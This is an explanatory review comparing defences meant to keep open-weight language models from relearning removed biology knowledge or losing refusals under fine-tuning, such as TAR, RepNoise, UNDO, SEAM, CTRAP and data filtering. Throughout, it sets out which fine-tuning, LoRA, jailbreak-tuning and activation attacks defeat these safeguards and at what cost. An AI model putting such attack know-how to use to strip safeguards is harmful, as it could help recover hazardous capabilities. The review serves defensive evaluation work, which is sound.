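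Both versions also complied with harmful requests more often than the original model did, so using TAR to reduce one danger could increase others. Qi and colleagues suggest that training the model to forget biology may have made it forget some of its refusal training.

The second release (v2) was also worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of each model's answers, or how unpredictable the text was. Fluent text usually has low perplexity. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2, which often replied with nonsense. This measure is crude, since repetitive text can also score low, but the examples they print leave little doubt that v2 was worse.

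The change in training data probably explains the difference between the releases. The developers found a large amount of forget-set material in the retain data for v1, which had trained the model to keep what it was supposed to lose, and they removed it before training v2. V2 no longer reveals its knowledge when the prompt changes, but it also handles ordinary biology much worse.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

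The first version of the TAR paper claimed the safeguard could survive thousands of fine-tuning steps and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The later version claims it can survive hundreds of steps, and its tests normally stop at 500.

Tamirisa and colleagues trace part of the original result to a fault in a software library. The library used its own default instead of the seeds they had chosen, so every data order in their test attacks had already appeared in the simulated attacks used to train TAR. After correcting this, they found the same variation at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had seen.

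They stand by the result at 500 steps. In five repeats of one attack with different data orders, the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps each time and varied only after that. They say the same was true of nearly all their attacks. They also point out that TAR learned to resist attacks much longer than the 64-step simulated ones. In the corrected tests, TAR's average biology score after attacks was 35.2%, up from 31.3% in the first version. RMU's average rose more, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so TAR's advantage over it grew slightly.

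Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly contradict the narrower claim, but other results do. In the TAR paper's own tests, LoRA and low learning rates broke the biology model within 500 steps. In the attacks by Rosati and colleagues, TAR failed in fewer than 130 steps on average at every learning rate except the lowest.

The highest learning rate that Rosati and colleagues used lies between two rates at which Tamirisa and colleagues' basic attack had left TAR at 25% after 500 steps. The base models differed slightly, and the attacks probably differed in other ways. Still, an evaluator who tried only one of the attacks would have called TAR either very strong or very weak at that learning rate.

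TAR's developers write that tamper resistance increases the initial effort an attack requires but that attackers can eventually get around it, and they don't present TAR as a complete solution. Qi and colleagues agree that methods like TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. They add that protection against accidental damage, such as losing a safeguard while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, would be useful even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

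How much extra work TAR creates for an attacker depends on what the attacker knows. If an attack works one time in five, the attacker needs five attempts on average and has to test the results. But the slower schedule works reliably in a single run of the same length, so most of that extra work disappears once someone has published the schedule. Someone still has to find such a schedule for each new defence.

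### What has been tested about optimizers

Qi and colleagues used AdamW for every attack on TAR and changed only the schedule, the trainer, the text and the use of LoRA, so these findings don't show that TAR fails when the attacker changes the optimizer.

The direct evidence on how TAR withstands different optimizers comes mainly from its developers. Their attacks with Adadelta recovered some of the biology knowledge, while those with two other optimizers recovered almost none. They tried each of these optimizers at only two learning rates, so a low score may only mean that neither rate suited that optimizer.

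The early jump in the loss suggests that an optimizer designed for steep losses might defeat TAR more easily, but this is still an inference. Rosati and colleagues have tested such optimizers, but their results with Muon compare an undefended model with one protected by SpecDef. Those results may not apply to TAR or RepNoise, which don't stretch the weights as SpecDef does.

The defender's optimizer can matter as well. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) describes experiments that keep the unlearning method and change only how the defender trains. One alternative to Adam is a zeroth-order optimizer, which estimates the direction of improvement without calculating gradients, by changing the weights slightly and checking whether the loss rises or falls. This is a much cruder way to train, and the resulting models looked worse than the others before any attack, but they resisted relearning better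 than models unlearned with Adam.

Alternating between the two kinds of optimizer gave the best balance between forgetting and resistance, and the frequency of switching made little difference. The experiments covered WMDP and two benchmarks of fictional authors and books. They show that models trained with the same unlearning loss can differ in how easily an attacker can retrain them. They didn't vary the attacker's optimizer.

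### Searching for the worst case

An evaluator can also use software to search for good attack settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 sets of hyperparameters for each combination of attack and model. The researchers then kept the most harmful result among the runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

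In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which rates compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended, one of them with TAR. These results show that a defence can look good against a few fixed attacks and then fail when someone tunes those attacks. StrongREJECT measures refusal, though, so the scores don't establish whether an attack recovered any unlearned biology.

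When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability, the search also selected models that scored as harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful. The limit matters less for WMDP, because a broken model's score falls to chance.

Luck only slightly inflates the best score from 40 runs on WMDP biology, so choosing that score does little to exaggerate the danger. A model that guesses on all 1,273 questions will usually score within about 1.2 points of 25%, and the best of 40 such models would reach only about 28% on average. Luck of that kind can't explain a score of 60%. Choosing the best run is also realistic, because an attacker can do the same.

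A fair measure of tamper resistance therefore takes the maximum over both settings and seeds:

$$R(B)=\max_{c\in C_B}\;\max_{1\le s\le k}\;A\big(\text{attack}_{c,s}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the released weights, $C_B$ is the set of attack settings the evaluator searched within a budget $B$, $k$ is the number of seeds per setting, and $A$ is accuracy on the removed knowledge. Searching more settings or adding seeds can raise $R$ but never lower it. A low $R$ is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the budget, including the number of steps, the text available to the attacker and the number of attempts.

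Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A similar rating for TAR would be based on the most effective of 26 attacks of 500 steps, which raised its biology score from 28% to 68%, averaged over three seeds.

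## Longer attacks and tests across many defences

Most tests of tamper resistance fix the length of the attack in advance, but someone who has the weights can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of continued training by running each attack for three epochs (full passes through the data) and measuring the model at 21 points along the way. They kept each attack's data and settings the same, whereas Qi and colleagues had changed the seeds, schedules and text of earlier attacks.

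They attacked four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They protected each one in turn with six defences:

- Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.
- Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) disturbs the weights instead, and pays more attention to the examples the model handles worst.
- Booster penalises the progress that one simulated step of harmful training would make.
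- SAM, combined with NPO, makes the model forget harmful answers.
- CTRAP and SDD try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

With three learning rates, there were 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. A judge model gave StrongREJECT scores to the answers to 1,000 harmful requests, based on how useful the answers would be. The researchers measured general ability with 600 questions from four multiple-choice tests.

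In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The size of the rise matters more than the number of runs that rose, because a defence that limits the rise to 0.022 has arguably worked. But on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost level with the undefended model at 0.528.

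Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay an attack without preventing it. The delay was usually short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about as much training as in the undefended model.

The results were not all alike, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, before → after |
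|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | below 0.07 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, so it repaired some of the damage the defence had done to the model's capability. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 mostly wrecked the model, whose ability fell to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions.

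VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. However, the defence had already lowered the model's general ability score by more than a third before the attack, from 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they attacked for only three epochs and can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

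Each run used a single seed, so chance could have made any one of them look better or worse, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72.

These results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. The six defences did not include TAR, RepNoise or UNDO, and most of the runs concern refusal. SAM was the only unlearning method, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to forget harmful answers instead of the WMDP biology it was designed for. None of the runs tested whether forgotten facts came back.

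*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence on RepNoise. Yi and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B with RepNoise and with NPO, then fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples. Both defended models were less harmful than an undefended model at first, but the difference had disappeared after about 400 steps. Yi and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their test also measured compliance with harmful requests.

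### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues think this erosion follows from how the defences work. They sort fifteen of them into four templates, each of which builds on an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ keeps the model refusing harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps it capable.

| Template | Defensive loss | Examples |
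|---|---|---|
| Robust region | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

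In the robust-region loss, $\delta$ is a change to the weights or activations, and $\Delta$ is the limited set of changes the defender prepares for. $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ is a penalty that falls as activations on harmful text lose their structure. In the look-ahead loss, $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the defender doesn't want in them. The coupling term ties progress on harmful text to damage on ordinary text.

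According to Zloczower and colleagues, every template protects only against limited attacks. A robust region does not extend beyond $\Delta$, and a look-ahead loss covers only attacks similar to the simulated ones. Information removal changes the model's activations at release, and coupling shapes how harmful and ordinary training are related at that point, but fine-tuning then alters both. With enough steps, an attacker can move the weights beyond anything the defender trained for, and the defender cannot respond after release.

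This argument explains why protection can run out, but not when. TAR's training simulated attacks of only 64 steps, yet the defence held for 500 or more in some tests. The argument is also too broad if it rests on the fact that nothing enforces a defence after release. That is true of every published model, including one that never saw the unwanted data, and such a model is still slow to learn the missing material. The argument is strongest against defences that leave a capability in the weights and block access to it. It would not apply to RepNoise if that method removed the information, but the probes in the original paper suggest that it doesn't.

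### Where distillation fits

UNDO trains a student with damaged weights to match an unlearned teacher. It fits none of the four templates because its loss includes no perturbation set, simulated attack, activation penalty or coupling term. Since it doesn't model the attacker, its training doesn't depend on assumed limits that an attacker could exceed. Its protection depends on how much of the original weights survives and on how much the teacher's outputs reveal.

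Lacking a model of the attacker doesn't by itself make distillation durable, since MaxEnt lacks one too and fine-tuning quickly reverses it. Lee and colleagues' first two students had nearly the same loss but relearned at very different speeds, because their starting weights differed. The four templates classify loss functions, so they can't capture this effect.

The argument about finite attackers suggests that if the old mechanism survives distillation in UNDO, longer fine-tuning should eventually recover it, much as it did in the six defences. A student that starts from random weights has no such mechanism to recover, so it should match the data-filtered model however long the attack lasts.

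Fine-tuning also teaches the subject, so both students would eventually learn it. It is therefore more useful to measure how far each student's score exceeds the data-filtered model's than whether it rises. Lee and colleagues' main attacks lasted 500 steps, so they don't show how this gap would develop over several thousand.

### Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model

These defences usually aim for what Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which means the model doesn't become harmful even when an attacker trains it to be. SEAM, CTRAP and SDD aim instead for self-destruction. They let the harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

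SEAM comes from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful answers and $g_b$ is the gradient on ordinary ones. The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, and the second trains refusals. The third pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to learn harmful answers, the loss $L_b$ on ordinary text changes to

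$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a^{\top} g_b$$

When the gradients oppose each other, $g_a^{\top} g_b$ is negative, so the step makes the model worse at ordinary text. Training on the cosine would normally require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of these derivatives by shifting the weights very slightly and measuring how each gradient changes.

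The approximation holds only near the released weights. As an attack moves the model away from them, both gradients change and may stop opposing each other. This is how Zloczower and colleagues' general objection applies to SEAM.

Before an attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four standard benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. For the next test, Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with the others. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100, and ability is the average benchmark score.

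| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6% | 3.8 | 50.9% |
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| 2.5 times higher | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 4 times higher | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| 10 times higher | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

Under stronger attacks, the SEAM model lost its ability, as it was designed to, while the undefended model became harmful and stayed capable. When the researchers removed the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced the model's ability, so this term causes the self-destruction.

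Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison achieved this, but the weakest attack in the table, which used the lowest learning rate, narrowly did.

Another test mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When one example in five was harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6 for the undefended model and 9.5 for SEAM. Wang and colleagues' figures show almost no loss of ability as the harmful share grows, although they describe a gradual one. The SEAM model's ability was 50.9% before this attack and 50.8% after it. SEAM kept the model fairly safe here without destroying it, so the protection probably came from the other two terms. The researchers report that SEAM also withstood several attacks adapted to it. They leave to future work attacks that train the model on a specific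 harmful task while preserving its capabilities.

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to give the same meaningless word, such as "error", whatever the input:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}});\; \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\big)$$

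The first term is the usual loss on safe and helpful answers. The second is low when the model, after one step of harmful fine-tuning, predicts the fixed word on general conversation. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and stays low during harmless fine-tuning. Their definition implies the reverse, so they presumably plotted it with the opposite sign. They designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and control the training settings, which is an easier case than published weights.

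SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, without any simulated attack steps. An attacker has to undo this behaviour, and doing so is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues' results are not encouraging for this strategy. Zephyr defended with CTRAP lost only about seven points of ability while its harmfulness rose to 0.521. At the highest learning rate, Llama-3.1-8B models defended with CTRAP or SDD finished about as harmful as the undefended model. The judge scores answers by how useful they are, so a model that had collapsed could not have scored this high. That experiment did not include SEAM. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some defended models, including ones with TAR or SEAM, also fail against attacks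 that involve no fine-tuning.

### Self-destruction in place of unlearning

Yi and colleagues propose replacing selective unlearning with self-destruction, which would make the model "unlearn everything" once harmful training begins. They argue that selective unlearning fails because it leaves the model's general ability to learn intact, which an attacker can use to teach the harmful task again.

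Their explanation fits refusal, where the model usually has the knowledge already and a few hundred examples show it how to behave. It is less convincing for facts like those Deeb and Roger recovered without training the model on them, because a model can't infer an arbitrary date, however quickly it learns.

A self-destructing form of unlearning would make training on the forget set damage performance on the retain set. The dangerous knowledge could stay in the weights, as long as trying to recover it broke the model. An evaluator couldn't distinguish this from removal using WMDP alone, and would also have to measure general ability at every checkpoint and read some of the model's answers. TAR already behaves a little like this, but Zloczower and colleagues class it as anchoring because they sort methods by their intended effect.

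The strategy may also be harder to apply to dangerous knowledge than to harmful requests. SEAM's harmful and ordinary examples differ in obvious ways, which makes it easier to train the model so that their gradients oppose each other. Virology papers and ordinary cell biology papers have much more in common, so their gradients probably overlap and would be harder to oppose. A researcher who fine-tuned the model on vaccine papers might also destroy it by accident.

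### A search across 21 models

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of an attack but tuned little else. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched over many settings at once. Their nine kinds of attack include full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful answers, both methods on harmless book text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers in French. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, add a manipulative prompt to the harmful training examples. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

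For each fine-tuning attack, the search varied the learning rate, length, schedule and prompt format, with each new trial based on earlier results. The longest attacks ran for 1,024 steps. The attack on internal representations was too slow to tune this way, so its results may understate how effective it can be.

Within the 10% limit on lost ability, one form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so these attacks differed little. Training on French text averaged 0.76, which shows that an attacker doesn't have to train in the language of the test. Even training on harmless text raised harmfulness with little loss of ability.

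The effect of further training after pretraining differed between model families. Qwen3 models that had received it were usually a little harder to make harmful than the base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version. In the Llama 3 family, the base versions scored lower. At eight billion parameters, the attacked base and instruction-tuned Llama models refused equally often, but the instruction-tuned one wrote slightly more specific and convincing answers. Similarly, small models could look resistant because they gave worse answers than larger ones, even though they complied about as often.

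TAR did better than most of the defended models in this test, lowering the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the difference was due to formatting, because the TAR model failed to give an answer letter 22% of the time. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the TAR model's score rose only to 24%.

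The choice of judge also affects the scores. Hossain and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini with a scoring guide, and the undefended model averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks. When they used a smaller model trained to predict such scores, the undefended model averaged 0.76 and TAR averaged 0.41. Zloczower and colleagues used this second kind of judge, so their figure of 0.53 for an undefended model isn't directly comparable with the higher scores in TamperBench.

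Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences from scratch on three models, using each defence's default settings. After malicious attacks on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the averages for Booster, SDD and two other defences were within 0.04 of the undefended average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models.

They then tested whether better settings would help, a reasonable check given how sensitive RepNoise was to its own. They weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength LoRA attack, the score was still at least 0.82 on every model with either defence. This directly supports Zloczower and colleagues' argument that a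 defender can prepare for a known, limited attack and gain almost nothing against a stronger one.

In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues let the attack search use two optimizers other than AdamW on an undefended Llama model, and found no stronger attack. AdamW is therefore a reasonable default, but the result doesn't show how well TAR would resist attacks that use the other two.

### Scoring the whole attack

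Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure biology knowledge instead of refusal. They also object to judging a defence only before and after an attack, because a model that holds for 400 steps and one that fails at step 50 can end with the same score. They define a tamper resistance score at each step $t$ and add it up over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

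This is the tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. Dahlgren and Muhamed measure both every 100 steps up to step 500. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack (the integral divided by $T$).

Suppose two invented models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Each starts with a safety of 0.75, which is what guessing gives, and ends at 0.35. Model A holds until step 400, while model B fails by step 100. Multiplying safety by capability gives these scores:

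| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 213 for A and 117 for B. Dividing by 500 gives 0.43 and 0.23, so A scores higher for lasting longer, although both models end in the same state. Because safety and capability are multiplied before adding, a model that was safe but useless for half the attack, then useful but unsafe for the other half, would score close to zero. Averaging safety and capability separately would not show that the model was never both safe and useful at the same time.

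But the integral doesn't isolate the effect of a defence. A third model with no defence, a safety of 0.35 and a capability of 0.75 would score 0.26 and rank above B. Something similar may have happened in the published ranking of eleven models, where Phi-3-Mini, which has no special protection against tampering, came first with 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances in its activations scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The difference of 0.005 is too small to mean much, since changing only the attacker's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

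TAR came last, with 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. Its average capability was 0.144. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it got only about 8% of the WMDP questions right. A model that had forgotten the answers and guessed would get about 25% right, for a safety of 0.75. The TAR model probably failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions. Capping safety at 0.75 would prevent this kind of failure from raising the integral.

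## Comparison with models that never saw the data, and what each route costs

A data-filtered model is the natural standard for an unlearned one because it has nothing to recover and can only learn. If both models go through the same attack, one can measure how much sooner the unlearned model reaches a given score:

$$h = \frac{T_{\text{filtered}}}{T_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $T$ is the number of steps to that score. At $h = 1$ the unlearned model has no head start, and at $h = 100$ it reaches the score in a hundredth of the steps. The robustness score that Lee and colleagues use instead fixes the number of steps and compares the same models' performance.

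The drawback of this standard is that it requires training a second model. Lee and colleagues could do this because their models were tiny. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did it with models of 6.9 billion parameters, close to the size used in most unlearning research. They released filtered and unfiltered versions, so other researchers can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a model that was never trained on most of the material.

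### Filtering biology out of the training data

The training data consisted of 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents, followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed, including about 92% of the web documents. A small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, then rejected any of the remaining documents that looked too similar to the forget set.

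O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents. They preferred removing too much to removing too little. In a test that included web text, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", so the filter must have removed plenty of harmless text about biology and medicine. To make up for the lost text, they trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over what remained.

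The table shows the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The WMDP columns use two harder versions of the biology test, and the last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter on web text, then on later text | WMDP, guessable questions removed | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List, then list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
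| List, then list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points here, whereas TAR lowered them by more than ten on average. Two of the filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, mostly because of a single reading test, but that may just be variation between training runs. These tests would miss damage in narrower subjects, such as clinical medicine, that share vocabulary with the list.

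These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' view that perfect filtering is impractical at this scale, but they suggest that a crude filter can be good enough if the developer accepts losing some harmless text. They also support the UNDO critic's proposal to filter with a classifier.

### How an ignorant model scores

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the question. All three got the same 405 questions right, so the researchers dropped those and kept 868. For the version with hidden options, they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

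On the full test, the model trained with the strictest filter scored 39.9% and the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. A model can therefore score about 40% with very little knowledge of this biology.

TAR's biology model scored 28.1% before attacks, and RMU's Zephyr scored 29.9%. These are different base models, so 40% isn't an exact standard for them, but both scores are probably below what a model of the same general ability would get if it lacked the knowledge. Unlearning seems to have stopped them from using clues in the options as well as their knowledge. Some of the recovery in a relearning attack may therefore be the return of ordinary test-taking skill, though this is unlikely to explain all of the recovery when a model climbs above 60%.

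The filtered model's lower score doesn't seem to come from too little training on multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with Circuit Breakers, used alone and with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training to draw out hidden abilities, then trains against them. Their main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with the post-training safeguards.

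When the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text instead, the Circuit Breakers models quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Siddiqui and colleagues had seen the same contrast in image classifiers.

Several things limit the main result. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate, and they didn't test UNDO, so their experiments don't provide a direct ranking of the three routes. Their plots average four attack runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at the same learning rate, instead of showing the most successful run. In a related experiment, a warm-up made the attacks slightly stronger, which suggests that a wider search would find faster ones.

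There also wasn't much knowledge to recover. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, and on the harder multiple-choice questions it scored only about eight points higher than the filtered models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on those questions. It is an open question whether filtering holds up as well in a model that would otherwise know that much more biology.

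One attack, which disturbed the filtered models' activations without changing their weights, worked surprisingly well. It raised multiple-choice scores but not scores with the options hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it gave the models a general way of guessing. Adding Circuit Breakers made the filtered models more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning.

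Teaching the models false biology was less successful. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors, then added the rewritten documents to the text used later in training. This slowed relearning a little on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it raised biology scores more often than it lowered them. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

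### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from abstracts in the forget set and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit Breakers interfered with the models' use of it, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But every model's defences failed when the attacker fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract.

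How much this matters depends on what the model adds. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that only repeats the answer offers little help. A more capable model could explain the paper, combine it with others and work out what to do next. These short questions don't measure those abilities.

A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit, by giving trusted users a version of the model connected to a biology database and everyone else the filtered model alone.

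Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. A model needs a source to give a precise fact about a virus, but it can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost any text in which people follow instructions. Filtering is therefore an alternative to unlearning, but much less of an alternative to the refusal defences.

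### What the defender pays

TAR's main runs have 750 outer steps, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 simulated steps. The total is this low because Tamirisa and colleagues take all the attacks in an outer step, with lengths from 1 to 64 steps, from one run. Running 64 separate attacks would take 2,080 steps per outer step and 1.56 million in total.

The defender also has to calculate the tamper-resistance gradient. Doing so at every fourth step adds 12,000 calculations, for a total of about 60,000. That is 120 times as many as in one 500-step attack, and they protect the model in one subject.

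TAR still takes much less computation than pretraining. If every simulated step used 64 passages of 256 tokens, the 48,000 steps would cover about 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.14% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. The memory requirements are heavier. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and had to move part of the training state off them during each simulated attack. A developer would probably worry more about TAR's damage to general ability than about the cost of computing.

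Distillation takes far more compute. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 GPU-hours. If UNDO at its strongest setting again needed 60–80% as many steps as retraining, it would take 9,400 to 12,500 GPU-hours for a model of that size, not counting compute for the teacher.

UNDO's distillation step needs text that covers everything the model should keep, so usually only the original developer can do it properly. Lee and colleagues had to use substitute text for Gemma, but they expect developers to have the data and compute. An outside group can apply TAR to downloaded weights, but for most models it couldn't run UNDO at full strength.

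O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took computation equal to 0.83% of that used in training, or 0.61% if the classifier reads only the later text. About half of the larger figure was used to generate examples for the classifier, so a developer could spread that half over several models.

Filtering takes a larger share when measured in machine time. The full run used 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the time it took to train a model. The researchers don't explain the gap, but keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of the run. A better-organised run could presumably get closer to the 1% figure, but 1% would be an unsafe budget for a first attempt on machines rented by the hour.

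Filtering has to come before training, and this can matter more than either figure. If a developer later finds that the filter missed something, or that another subject is dangerous, it has to train the model again, whereas TAR and UNDO can start from a finished model. The choice of what to filter also applies to everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second version.

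### What the attacker pays

The 10,000-step attack took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, roughly 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. They acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more.

They think good training text is the more likely bottleneck, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to build a suitable collection. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. I expect the estimate for an attacker is too high for the proxy text and perhaps too low for the actual hazardous text.

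The $200,000 also paid for experts to write thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Text about actual weapons would be much harder to find and check than the biology forget set, which consists of papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

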